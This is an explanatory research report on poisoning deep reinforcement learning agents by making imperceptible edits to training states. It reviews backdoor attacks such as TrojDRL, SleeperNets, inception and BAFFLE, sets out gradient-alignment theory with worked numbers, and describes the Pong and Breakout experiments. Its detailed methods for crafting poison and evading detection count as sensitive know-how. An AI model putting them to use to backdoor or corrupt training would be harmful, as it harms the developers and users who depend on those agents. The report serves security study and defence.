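# Poisoning deep reinforcement learning agents through imperceptible changes to training states

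## How agents learn from data, and what the attacker may change

In data poisoning, an attacker alters a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to play games, control robots or drive simulated cars, can be poisoned this way. Such an agent learns from records of what it observed, what it did, what reward followed and what it observed next. In state-only poisoning, the attacker edits some of the recorded observations by amounts too small for a person to see, but does not change the actions, the rewards or the agent's parameters. Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Execute Order 66*, showed on two Atari games that such edits can make an agent commit a mistake chosen by the attacker while it otherwise still plays.

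### States, actions, rewards and values

This report uses Breakout, one of those two games, as an example throughout. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into rows of bricks at the top. The agent has four *actions*: move left, move right, stay put, or start the game. The *reward* is the change in score, so breaking a brick gives a positive reward and most time steps give zero.

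The *state* is what the agent sees at one time step. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, shrank each screen to a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels and stacked the last four images into one state. The stack shows a moving ball's direction and speed, which a single image does not. Each state is therefore a block of 28,224 numbers. A robot's state might be a much shorter list of joint angles and velocities.

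"State" can mean either the game program's internal condition, which the agent never reads, or the observation the agent receives. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) explains that researchers often simplify by assuming that the observation reveals this hidden condition, and then write both as *s*. The difference matters for poisoning because an attacker who edits a recorded state changes the picture but not the game itself, including the ball's path and the score.

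A *transition* is one training record, (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s′*), which contains the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The *policy* is the learned rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, for example 40% left, 30% right, 25% stay and 5% start. The agent is trained to achieve a high *return*, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards weighted less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the reward for breaking a brick 50 steps from now counts about 0.61 times as much as the reward for breaking one immediately. A *value function* estimates the expected return, either from a state, *V*(*s*), or from taking a particular action in that state, *Q*(*s*, *a*). In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks represent the policy, the value function or both, and training makes many small adjustments to the networks' parameters.

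### Two ways of learning from a transition

Deep Q-learning, the method of Mnih and colleagues, trains a network that takes in a state and outputs one estimate of *Q* for each action. Suppose the agent moves left, gets no reward, and arrives in a new state where the network's highest estimate is 2.0. The learning target for "left" is then the reward plus the discounted estimate, 0 + 0.99 × 2.0 = 1.98. If the network's current estimate for moving left is 1.80, the training step raises it slightly. Once trained, the agent picks whichever action has the highest estimate.

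Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, adjusts the policy itself. It uses the value function to estimate whether an action turned out better than expected (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*). For the same transition, with *V*(*s*) = 1.80 and *V*(*s′*) = 2.0, the difference is 0 + 0.99 × 2.0 − 1.80 = 0.18. The full method adds up such differences over several later steps to get the action's *advantage*. A positive advantage raises the probability of moving left in that state, and a negative one lowers it. PPO also caps how much changing an action's probability can improve the training objective on one batch of data. With the limit that did best in the paper's comparison, raising a probability from 25% brings no further improvement past 30%.

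Both calculations use the reward once and the states twice, to represent the situation being evaluated and to estimate future rewards. On the many steps of Breakout where the reward is zero, a single-step calculation depends entirely on the networks' outputs for two stacks of images. An attacker who cannot change the score can therefore still influence learning by changing those images.

The two methods keep their data for different lengths of time. Mnih and colleagues stored the most recent million frames in a *replay memory* and drew random batches of 32 transitions from it, so one transition could shape many updates. PPO gathers a batch with the current policy, makes several passes over it, and then collects new data. Foley and colleagues point out that poison made for an earlier policy therefore soon drops out of training, so the attacker has to keep making more as the agent changes.

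Both examples are *online* learning, in which the agent gathers its own data as it trains. In *offline* learning, the agent trains on a fixed dataset collected by other policies or people and does not interact with the environment until training is over. *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual reasons for learning offline, which are that gathering experience can be slow, expensive or dangerous. Its robot-control and driving datasets contain between 100,000 and two million records. An offline attacker edits the data once, before training begins, and cannot adjust the attack afterward.

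### Poisoning and its neighbours

Foley and colleagues divide poisoning attacks into two classes that are also used in the security literature. An *availability* attack lowers the model's overall performance, so a poisoned Breakout agent would play badly. An *integrity* attack causes one chosen misbehaviour and tries to keep everything else intact. For example, the agent plays well until it reaches a particular *target state*, where it moves left when it should move right. Integrity attacks are harder to notice because the agent's average score, which is the usual check, may look fine. They are also harder to carry out in reinforcement learning, because training is unstable and heavy edits to the training data can ruin the agent.

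A *backdoor* is an integrity attack that makes the agent misbehave when a *trigger*, such as a small square in the corner of the screen, appears in a state. The attacker can add the trigger to any state after training. An attack on a target state doesn't require adding a trigger, because the agent may reach that state during normal play.

Poisoning also differs from older attacks that perturb the live observations of a trained agent. Those attacks leave training alone and last only as long as the attacker keeps supplying altered images, whereas a poisoned agent carries the fault in its parameters. In its review of earlier attacks, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists rewards, actions and the environment's dynamics as the common targets during training, and puts perturbed observations under attacks at decision time. Small edits to observations during training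 fit neither category, which may be part of why the literature on them is fairly thin.

State-only poisoning resembles what are often called clean-label attacks in image classification, which change the inputs of training examples but keep the labels correct. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates these from attacks that change the labels. In state-only poisoning, the recorded action and reward are genuine, so an inspector who checked them against the original game would find nothing wrong.

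### Four choices that define the attacker

A *threat model* specifies what the attacker can and cannot do. For state-only poisoning, it consists of four choices, and results under different choices are not directly comparable.

The attacker can alter only the states (*s*, *s′* or both), not *a*, *r*, the learning algorithm or the network's parameters. The next state of one transition is the starting state of the following one, and with stacked frames a single image normally appears in four consecutive states. An attacker who edits one copy but not the others leaves a mismatch that a simple comparison would expose. To avoid this, *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) includes a variant of its attack in which an edited state appears identically as the next state of one transition and the starting state of the following one.

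The *perturbation bound*, written epsilon, is the most that each number may change. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible change is 1. With an epsilon of 1, each value may rise by 1, fall by 1 or stay the same. With an epsilon of 8, it may rise or fall by up to 8, about 3% of the scale. Papers often write these bounds as 1/255 and 8/255 because many networks rescale their inputs to between 0 and 1.

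A change with an epsilon of 1 is almost invisible, but the bound applies to each value separately and does not limit how many values change. With three options for each of 28,224 numbers, the count of possible edited versions of a single Breakout state has more than 13,000 digits. The attacker searches among these versions for one that moves the network in a direction that helps the attack. Random changes of similar size are much weaker. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025), for example, adds random noise at 5% of each feature's normal spread to imitate a failing sensor.

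Joint angles and velocities have no 0-to-255 scale, and people don't view them as images, so "too small to see" needs another definition. Hu and colleagues keep their edits close to the size of the errors the victim's model already makes when it predicts the next state. This is a sensible substitute, although it makes the meaning of "small" depend on how accurate the model is.

The *poisoning rate* is the share of training transitions that the attacker changes. A higher rate gives the attacker more influence over the agent but also does more harm to its normal performance. Gong and colleagues found that this performance tended to fall as the rate rose from 10% to 40%. Published rates range from thousandths of a percent to more than a quarter of the data. Attacks should be ranked by these rates only when the other three choices match, because an attacker who can rewrite rewards needs to change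 far fewer transitions than one who can't.

Finally, a *white-box* attacker can read the parameters of the model under attack, while a *black-box* attacker cannot. Foley and colleagues assume white-box access, but their attacker cannot set the parameters. White-box access is a demanding assumption for an online learner, because the parameters change with every update and the attacker has to track them. In their main experiments, Hu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model's design, starting parameters and training objective. They also test a "gray-box" attacker who lacks the exact parameters or does not know the task.

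### Attacks that also rewrite actions or rewards

Most published attacks on training data give the attacker more to write with. In TrojDRL, an early backdoor attack, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, in *TrojDRL*, stamped a 3-by-3 grey square on some game images. If the agent then took the attacker's chosen action, they set the reward to +1, and otherwise to −1. Editing 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, was enough for the trained agents to choose that action 99% to 100% of the time when the square appeared. The rewards did much of the work. When Kiourti and colleagues handed out only the +1s on Breakout and dropped the −1s, the attack failed. (They also describe "untargeted" attacks, by which they mean a trigger that sets off random actions. Elsewhere the word usually means a general loss of performance.)

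*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) adapts the false reward to each situation, so that the attacker's chosen action looks best whatever would have followed. The resulting rewards are conspicuous. In the Atari game Q\*bert, where natural rewards lie between 0 and 1, TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced rewards as high as +6 and as low as −5. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) notes that a rule flagging any reward outside the natural range would catch such values without false alarms. Its "inception" attack keeps rewards within the range and falsifies the record of actions instead. For example, when a car drives forward and does well, the attacker adds the trigger to the stored image and changes the recorded action from "forward" to "turn right". The agent learns that turning right is rewarded whenever the trigger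 is in view.

Two attacks poison offline datasets in similar ways. BAFFLE (Gong and colleagues) first trains an agent to do as badly as possible, then copies its worst actions into 10% of the records, together with a trigger and a high reward. *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) needs to poison only 5%, because it picks the transitions from which the learner has most to learn. Its trigger sets one sensor reading to a high but legitimate value that does not fit the readings around it.

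The table lists these alongside the two attacks that don't change actions or rewards. SWAAP, the attack by Hu and colleagues, targets a *world model*, which is a learned model that predicts the next state and lets the agent plan ahead.

| Attack | Source | State | Action | Reward | Form of the state change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-only, on Atari | Foley and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Any value, by at most epsilon |
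| SWAAP | Hu and colleagues | Next state only | No | No | Near the model's usual prediction error |
| TrojDRL, weak attacker | Kiourti and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Small grey square |
| TrojDRL, strong attacker | Kiourti and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Small grey square |
| SleeperNets | Rathbun and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Added trigger pattern |
| Inception | Rathbun and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Added trigger pattern |
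| BAFFLE | Gong and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | White patch, or three fixed velocity readings |
| CS-GBA | Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | One reading set to its 95th percentile |

In the lower six rows, the attacker teaches the agent a false association by pairing a pattern with an action and a reward that makes the action look good. The attackers in the top two rows cannot falsify rewards, so they can influence the agent only by changing states.

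### Where someone could alter observations

The earliest place an attacker can change the data is at the source of the observations. Kiourti and colleagues give the example of a hacked simulator that the victim trusts for training. On a physical robot, the equivalent would be the camera or the link that carries its images.

The attacker may also change the data later, on the machine that does the training. SleeperNets (Rathbun et al.) assumes that the attacker has broken into that server or desktop. The attacker lets the agent finish an episode, reviews the whole record, and edits it in the replay memory (for deep Q-learning) or the newly collected batch (for PPO) before the learner uses it. Unlike someone who tampers with each image as it arrives, this attacker knows how the episode turned out before deciding what to change. A cloud company that trains agents for customers would have the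 same access without breaking in.

In offline learning, an attacker may also change the shared dataset. Gong and colleagues observe that whoever publishes or maintains a public dataset can alter it, and that almost anyone can contribute one. Hu and colleagues consider a later stage, when a developer adapts an existing world model with recordings from robots in use. They say an attacker could gain access through a compromised logging path, a data-aggregation service or an insider with write access, and argue that these recordings are easier to reach than the original training data.

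These positions do not all fit the state-only threat model equally well. An attacker who controls the training server could change rewards as easily as images, and would leave rewards alone by choice, to avoid detection. An attacker who taps a camera link may be able to change only images, but the attack by Foley and colleagues also requires reading the agent's parameters, which such an attacker normally could not do. Foley and colleagues call their assumptions more realistic than control over the agent's rewards and policy. That seems right for what the attacker must change, but read access to the parameters is harder to get. It is most plausible for an insider, or where the victim starts from a model whose parameters are public.

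## Theory: how changed states can redirect learning

The theory of state-only poisoning concerns how much an attacker can control learning by making small edits to the states, and how long the effect lasts. Much of it comes from work on clean-label attacks against image classifiers.

### Two nested problems

The attacker wants to minimise an *adversarial loss*, a number that is small when the trained agent misbehaves as intended. Foley and colleagues use one that amounts to −log π(*a*\* | *s*\*), where *s*\* is the target state and *a*\* is the action the attacker wants there. The loss is 0.69 if the agent takes that action half the time and 0.01 if it does so 99% of the time.

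The attacker doesn't set the agent's parameters, θ, which come out of training on the edited data. With *D* for the clean data and Δ for the edits, the problem is:

- Outer problem: choose Δ to minimise L_adv(θ(Δ)), within the limits on epsilon and the poisoning rate.
- Inner problem: θ(Δ) is whatever minimises the ordinary training loss, L_train(*D* + Δ, θ).

Mathematicians call this a *bilevel* problem. To improve an edit step by step, the attacker must know how the final parameters would shift if one pixel in one record changed slightly, which requires differentiating through every update of the training run. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) call this intractable for deep networks. An earlier attack, MetaPoison, approximated it by computing only a couple of updates ahead, using 24 copies of the model. Geiping and colleagues estimate that this used as much computation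 as 8,893 passes of normal training.

"Intractable" now slightly overstates the difficulty of computing gradients through training. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) computed exact gradients through whole training runs by saving a few checkpoints and recomputing the steps between them. They rewrote 1,000 of 40,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point. The method has to replay the run exactly, and it needs a smoothed version of training because gradients through standard training are often infinite or useless. Poison made on the smoothed version still reduced an ordinary model's accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%. However, the attacker could replace images outright and change their labels,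 so the result doesn't show what small edits can do.

An attacker of online reinforcement learning must also edit each round of training data before the next round exists, a difficulty that more computing does not remove. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, formulate the attack as a sequence of nested problems, one for each round of data collection. Each edit affects later data, because an agent with a changed policy visits different states. In their example, an attacker who wants a low total reward lures the agent into a less rewarding action, which then leads it to a state with a much higher reward. They also note that choosing which rounds to attack on a limited budget resembles problems that are NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient exact method for them. An offline attacker avoids much of this, because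 the dataset is already complete.

### Gradient alignment

Geiping and colleagues replaced the nested problem with a much easier one. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a particular photo of an otter as a Labrador. Adding that photo to the training set with the label "Labrador" would teach the classifier this mistake, but the attacker is not allowed to do that. The attacker can instead edit real photos of Labradors so that training on them pushes the parameters in roughly the same direction as training on the mislabelled otter would.

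The measure of "roughly the same direction" is a cosine. Let *g*_adv be the gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to the parameters, and let *g*_poison be the sum of the training gradients of the edited examples. The attacker minimises

B = 1 − (*g*_adv · *g*_poison) / (‖*g*_adv‖ ‖*g*_poison‖).

The fraction is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The attack compares only the gradients' directions because their lengths vary greatly over a training run. Hu and colleagues give a similar reason for using the cosine against world models. However, Geiping and colleagues found a regime for small, thin networks in which matching both the length and direction of the gradients made a stronger attack.

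The attack starts from a trained clean model and keeps its parameters fixed, so computing the edits doesn't require retraining the victim's model. It computes how B would change with each pixel of the edited pictures, and moves every pixel a little in the direction that lowers B. A *projection* then moves any pixel that has passed the limit back to it. With an epsilon of 8, a pixel that began at 100 must end between 92 and 108, so if the last step took it to 113, the projection returns it to 108. Geiping and colleagues repeated this for 250 steps from each of eight random starting points and kept the edits with the lowest B.

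### The Adversarial Descent proposition

Why should one step's alignment lead to a compromised model? Geiping and colleagues adapt a classical result from optimisation. They assume that the adversarial loss cannot fall forever and that it is *smooth*, which means that its gradient changes by at most some constant *L* times the distance the parameters move. The victim trains by plain gradient descent with step size α, so the parameters move by −α *g*_train, where *g*_train is the gradient of the whole training loss. If *c* is the cosine between *g*_train and *g*_adv, smoothness gives

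new L_adv ≤ old L_adv − α *c* ‖*g*_adv‖ ‖*g*_train‖ + α² *L* ‖*g*_train‖².

The middle term is the attacker's gain from alignment. The last term is the most that curvature can take back. The gain is larger, and the adversarial loss must fall, whenever

α *L* < *c* ‖*g*_adv‖ / ‖*g*_train‖.

(This last ratio is upside down in the printed proposition but correct in the appendix proof.) Under the proposition, the gradient of the adversarial loss also shrinks to zero if the cosine stays above some fixed positive number from some point in training onward. Strictly, this also requires step sizes that do not shrink too fast, or training could stall first.

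If the cosine is 0.155 and the two gradients are equally long, α*L* must be below 0.155. If the training gradient is ten times as long as the adversarial one, the limit drops to 0.0155. The adversarial gradient usually gets shorter as the attack nears its goal, so this limit is hardest to meet near the end. A gradient of zero doesn't guarantee success, since the loss may have settled on a plateau where the model still classifies the otter correctly.

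The cosine in the proposition also involves the whole training gradient, most of which comes from clean data. Geiping and colleagues found that clean training pushes against the attack, with a consistently negative cosine. If 1% of the examples are poisoned, each must on average push 99 times as hard toward the attacker's goal as a clean example pushes away from it, just to cancel the effect of the clean data.

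The strongest assumption, as Geiping and colleagues acknowledge, is that alignment persists. They optimise alignment at one setting of the parameters, but the victim's training passes through thousands of others. Their evidence for persistence is that the average cosine they measured in a poisoned network stayed positive throughout training.

*DPOison-VL* (2026), which poisons preference data for models that handle images and text, has a theorem that partly fills this gap. It bounds the result after *H* steps of size η using only the alignment *A*₀ measured at the start. The attacker's gain grows in proportion to *HηA*₀, while the error from relying on an old measurement grows with (*Hη*)². Over a long enough run, the error outgrows the gain, so the starting alignment has to exceed a threshold. This threshold rises roughly with the square root of the distance the model has to move before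 its preference flips, so quadrupling the distance roughly doubles the alignment needed.

### What it did to image classifiers

Geiping and colleagues tested the approach on ImageNet, a set of more than a million labelled photos. They edited 0.05% of the training images with an epsilon of 8, and newly trained networks misclassified the chosen photo 80% of the time. Making the poison took under four hours on a graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days or more with MetaPoison.

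The attack succeeded less often in other tests. On a public CIFAR-10 benchmark with 1% of images poisoned and the same epsilon, it succeeded in 45% of trials on the type of network the poison was made for, and in 8% on a quite different type. In one test with an epsilon of 16, randomly cropping and flipping the training images, which is standard practice, cut success from 100% to 32.5%. Success rose back to 91% when the attackers made the poison with cropping in mind.

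The attack's success also varies widely between targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran it on 100 pictures of planes, trying to make models misclassify each one as each of the nine other classes. The average success rate was 79%, but the attack succeeded in all eight trials in 59% of cases and in less than 40% of trials in 17% of cases. Pictures that clean models classified correctly throughout training were the hardest to attack. By analogy, a target state in which well-trained agents nearly always choose the same action should be harder to attack than one where they have no strong preference.

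### From labels to actions

A policy gradient method, such as PPO, has no labels. For each transition it computes roughly

*A* × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*),

where *A* is the advantage, and moves the parameters along it. The action plays the part of the label, and the advantage sets how hard to push and in which direction. A state-only attacker can write in neither. But ∇ log π(*a* | *s*) also depends on *s*, and that is enough to carry the cosine objective over. Foley and colleagues minimise the same B, with the agent's training loss in place of the classifier's.

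A very simple policy shows how this works. There are two actions, left and right, and one grey image of 84 by 84 pixels, so *s* is a list of 7,056 numbers. The policy has one weight per pixel, and the probability of moving left is 1 / (1 + e^(−*w*·*s*)). For this policy,

∇ log π(left | *s*) = (1 − π(left | *s*)) × *s*.

The gradient is the state multiplied by a positive number. If the recorded action is left and the advantage is positive, the cosine between the training update and the update the attacker wants is the cosine between the training state *x* and the target state *t*.

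Suppose the states *x* and *t* each have 7,056 pixels, and every pixel is +0.2 or −0.2. Each state then has length √(7,056 × 0.04) = 16.8. If the two states agree in sign on exactly half the pixels, their inner product is zero, so training on *x* has no effect on what the agent does in *t*. The attacker then shifts every pixel of *x* by epsilon, up where the matching pixel in *t* is positive and down where it is negative. Each shift adds 0.2 × epsilon to the inner product.

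| Epsilon | Inner product with *t* | Length of edited *x* | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16.80 | 0 |
| 1/255 | 7,056 × 0.2 × 0.00392 = 5.5 | 16.80 | 0.020 |
| 8/255 | 7,056 × 0.2 × 0.0314 = 44.3 | 17.01 | 0.155 |

One update changes *w*·*t* by the step size × *A* × (1 − π) × the inner product. With a step size of 0.01, the advantage of 0.18 from the earlier example and an even starting policy, the edit at 8/255 raises the probability of moving left in the target state from 50% to about 51%, and the edit at 1/255 raises it to about 50.1%. This can happen even if the agent has never visited the target state.

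### Why many tiny changes add up

No pixel here changes by more than 3% of the scale, and each contributes at most 0.006 to the inner product. The total is large because all 7,056 contributions have the same sign. Random noise of the same size would have contributions of both signs, which would mostly cancel, so a typical inner product would be about 0.5, compared with 44 for the deliberate edit. The ratio is the square root of the number of pixels, which is 84. For a robot whose state has only 16 numbers, the ratio would be 4, so small edits should have much less effect.

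A single edit at 1/255 is weak. Two unrelated states of this kind, with signs picked at random, typically have a cosine of about ±0.012, so 0.020 barely stands out from chance. The attacker gains an advantage by repeating the edit. If 100 edited transitions have original states at right angles to one another and to *t*, the original parts of their gradients point in different directions. When the gradients are added up, the sum of these parts grows more slowly than the sum of the added part, which is the same in all 100. The cosine of the total rises to about 0.19 at 1/255 and 0.84 at 8/255. Clean transitions in the same batch would dilute this effect.

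When the advantage is negative, the training step makes the recorded action less likely. If that action is left, moving the pixels toward *t* would teach the agent to avoid left in the target state, so the attacker has to subtract the pattern instead. The inner product of the edited state with *t* is then −44, and the negative advantage flips its sign, so the update again pushes the agent toward left. If the recorded action is right, the attacker has to subtract the pattern when the advantage is positive and add it when the advantage is negative. The attacker therefore has to know the action and the advantage of each transition, although it changes neither. If it added the same pattern to every state, much of the effect would cancel out.

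The example makes the attack look easier than it would be on real Breakout frames, which share most of their background and so are rarely at right angles before the edit. If *x* and *t* were identical, their inner product would be 282, and the edit's contribution of 44 would change it by only 16%. The attack would then depend on the pushes from unaltered frames roughly cancelling out, as they may late in training, when actions do better than expected about as often as they do worse.

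White-box access matters in a deep network because the gradient is no longer just the state times a number, so the attacker has to use the network's parameters to compute the best direction for each pixel. The attacker also can't produce every possible gradient. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, point out that a small colour picture has 3,072 adjustable numbers, far fewer than a typical network has parameters. Their attacker could remake the poison at every step and use any valid picture and label. It reduced a classifier to guessing with as little as 1% poison, but was less effective overall than an attacker who submits false gradients directly. An attacker who must keep the edits within epsilon and leave the action and reward unchanged has a much smaller set of possible gradients.

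### Changing the value targets

The attacker can also work through the learning target in deep Q-learning, which includes the network's best estimate for the next state.

Suppose that moving left has an honest target of 1.98, as before. Moving right leads to a state with a best estimate of 1.70, so its target is 0 + 0.99 × 1.70 = 1.68, and the agent should prefer left. If the network responds to each of the 28,224 numbers in that next state with an average strength of 0.0005, a coordinated edit at 8/255 can raise the estimate by 28,224 × 0.0005 × 0.0314 = 0.44. The calculation becomes

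0 + 0.99 × (1.70 + 0.44) = 2.12,

and right now looks better than left. The reward in the record is still the true one, zero.

Raising a target is easier than lowering it, because the attacker can raise the best estimate by inflating the estimate for just one action, but can lower it only by reducing the estimate for every action that would otherwise be the best. An inflated value also raises the targets of earlier transitions whose next state is the one where the agent moved right.

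Unaltered records of the same move counteract the false target. A learner that minimises squared error settles near the average of its targets. If one in ten similar transitions has the false target of 2.12 and the rest have 1.68, the average is about 1.7, and left still has the higher estimated value. More than two-thirds of the transitions would need the false target before right had the higher value. This route therefore looks most promising for situations that are rare in the data.

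PPO is vulnerable to the same attack if it computes advantages after the edit. The attacker still can't set an advantage directly, but it can shift one by changing the state. Lowering *V*(*s′*) by 0.44 changes the earlier advantage from +0.18 to −0.26, so the training step discourages an action that had turned out well.

### Where the conditions fail in reinforcement learning

The Adversarial Descent proposition assumes that the victim follows the plain gradient of a training loss. Reinforcement learning departs from this assumption in several ways.

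The inequality for a single step requires only the *adversarial* loss to be smooth and fixed. It holds for any direction the victim moves in, as long as the cosine is positive, so the training loss can change. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020) note in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* that this loss does change with the policy in most reinforcement learning. As a result, edits that align the gradients at one step may no longer do so after the agent has improved and its data have changed.

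The assumption that the alignment persists matters less for an online attacker, who has to make new poison for every batch anyway. The alignment then only has to last for the few passes PPO makes over that batch, which fits the one-step argument well. An offline attacker edits the data only once, so the alignment has to last throughout training.

PPO's cap on changes in an action's probability also interferes with the attack. Once the action in a poisoned transition reaches the cap, that transition stops contributing to the policy gradient. Most implementations also use the Adam optimiser, which rescales each parameter's step separately, so the parameters don't move exactly along the gradient that the attacker aligned.

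Deep Q-learning fits the proposition worst because its targets depend on the network's own estimates and its update isn't true gradient descent on any fixed loss. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that even with a linear network, this kind of learning may never converge to the right values when the data comes from another policy.

Evidence also conflicts on how far an update at one state spreads to others, which the whole argument relies on. Researchers call this spread *interference*, and it is roughly the same as gradient alignment. Bengio and colleagues measured it on three Atari games by checking how one update changed the loss at states up to 30 steps away. They found that the effect was more than ten times smaller for Q-learning than for networks trained toward fixed targets, and concluded that Q-learning agents tend to memorise. This should make these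 agents harder to steer through gradient alignment.

*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), however, suggests that an update's effects spread widely. It reports that in a typical run of deep Q-learning on Atari, a single update changes the preferred action in about 10% of all states. Both findings can be true, because where the estimates for two actions are nearly equal, a tiny change in values is enough to swap them. An attacker's small push may therefore change the agent's choice in a target state, but the next clean update may change it back.

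### Learners that use a lookup table

The simplest reinforcement learners use a table with one row per state instead of a network. Updating one row leaves the others unchanged. In terms of the worked example, the gradients for two different states always have an inner product of zero, however similar the states look, so small edits cannot align the gradients.

When a learner stores its values in a table, the size of an edit to a state doesn't matter. In a grid world with 12 squares, an edited record names either a square that isn't on the list, which is an obvious error, or a different square, which is a plainly false report. Training would still be harmed if a careless learner added a row for every unknown state, because the new row's default value would corrupt the target for the preceding transition, whatever the size of the edit.

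Tables still aren't a useful defence for video games, because nearly every stack of frames is new and a table would learn almost nothing from it. Networks can play Atari because they treat similar images similarly, and the attack exploits this property.

### Scrambling states in plain view

Under certain assumptions, state-only poisoning can do harm that no learning method can undo if the edits don't have to be small. Lu, Lai and Xu (2025), in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, study an attacker who picks a random relabelling of the states before training and applies it to every observation. With three states, there are six possible relabellings. The victim may know about the attack and the probability of each relabelling, but not which one the attacker drew.

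Their theorem treats the victim's task as a guessing game. Several versions of the environment's dynamics are possible, each with a different best policy, and using the wrong policy costs at least some amount *G* in value. (The paper writes this amount as epsilon, but it has nothing to do with a limit on pixel changes.) If *P* is the chance that even the best possible guess about the true dynamics is wrong, then

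expected loss ≥ *G* × *P*.

Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a minimum for *P* based on how little the scrambled data reveal about the truth. With six equally likely versions and a fully random relabelling, the data reveal nothing about which version is true, so *P* is 5/6. The name "rate-distortion" comes from the branch of information theory that Lu and colleagues use to design the scrambling. In a separate example with three states and two possible versions, they calculate that the agent loses 44.3% of the value it could otherwise have achieved.

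The theorem proves that the limit lies in the data, not the learner, so it also applies to lookup tables. It doesn't show that small or rare edits are impossible to overcome. The relabelling changes the whole training record, and a person inspecting it would see impossible transitions between states. The test on a pole-balancing task was no subtler, since it shifted the reported angle of the pole by 0.3 radians, when the game normally ends at a tilt of about 0.21.

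Whether an attack is "invincible" also depends on what else the victim can see. The bound covers only the information in the scrambled dynamics. In the six-version example, each state-action pair has a different reward, and the attacker does not change the rewards. A victim who knew the reward table could therefore identify the true state at each step from the reward and undo the relabelling. In a game like Breakout, where the reward is zero on most steps, rewards would reveal much less.

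## Experiments on game-playing agents attacked during training

Two early studies tested whether an attacker can redirect a game-playing agent's learning by changing only what the agent sees. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, attacked a deep Q-network learning Pong without reading its parameters. Foley and colleagues (NeurIPS workshop, 2021; posted online January 2022) attacked PPO agents on Breakout and on Seaquest, a submarine game with 18 actions, using an attacker that could read the agents' parameters. Their test was much stricter because the attacker aimed to induce one particular action in one particular state, while the Pong attacker aimed only to make the agent lose.

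### A replica that learns alongside the victim

The Pong attacker intercepts frames between the game and the agent. It can alter any pixel, but it cannot alter the score. It knows the reward function, the format of the frames and roughly how often the agent updates its *target network*, a second copy of the Q-network that computes the learning targets and stays fixed between updates to keep training stable. It does not know the agent's parameters.

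Before the victim starts training, the attacker trains a Q-network of its own with the score reversed, which produces a policy that is good at losing. It also creates a replica of the victim's network with random parameters. Then, at every time step, the attacker:

1. observes the victim's last state, action and reward, and the next state that the game has produced;
2. looks up the action that the losing policy would take in that next state;
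3. computes a change to the next state that makes the replica give that action the highest value;
4. trains the replica on the altered transition;
5. shows the altered state to the victim.

Suppose the ball is rising, and the victim's network assigns a value of 0.5 to moving up and 0.3 to moving down. The attacker alters the state so that the network assigns 0.6 to moving down. The learning target for the previous move is then 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.59 instead of 0.50, and it is based on the wrong next action. The victim also acts on the altered state, so it moves down and may miss the ball. If it misses, the true reward of −1 trains the victim to avoid moving down when it sees that altered state. This counteracts the attack, so the attacker has to keep finding new alterations as the victim learns.

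Behzadan and Munir first checked that such alterations exist. At intervals during training, they took 100 random pairs of consecutive states from the victim's memory and tried to make the network prefer a different, randomly chosen action. They used two standard methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel's value by the same small amount, in whichever direction helps the attack. The Jacobian saliency map method (JSMA) changes only the most influential pixels. With direct access to the network, JSMA succeeded every time. FGSM had a fixed limit on the size of the change, and its success rate fell by about one percentage point for every 100,000 training observations.

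More than 70% of the alterations made for the original network also affected a second network of similar design trained on the same stored experience. This suggested that an attacker could design alterations using a replica instead of the victim itself. In the full attack, which used JSMA on every observation, the victim's reward quickly fell below that of an unattacked agent, and the victim kept losing for the rest of the experiment.

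The falling score is limited evidence that the victim learned the attacker's losing policy, because an agent that has learned nothing also loses at Pong. Even the unattacked agent was a poor player. It won 51% of its games against a computer opponent of modest skill after about 16 hours of training, and it took two weeks to pass 80%. Behzadan and Munir do not report how often the victim chose the losing policy's action. They also kept altering the frames throughout, so the victim may have lost partly because the current frame misled it, as in an attack on a fully trained agent.

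It is also unclear whether a person would have noticed the changes. The paper limits their size to epsilon but gives no value for it. JSMA typically makes large changes to a few pixels, which could be visible as specks on Pong's plain background.

### Altering only some of the frames

*Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017), a follow-up by the same pair, supplied some of the missing evidence. They let agents learn to play Pong and Breakout well, then began using FGSM to alter each observation with a fixed probability. The limit on the changes was 0.004, or about 1/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

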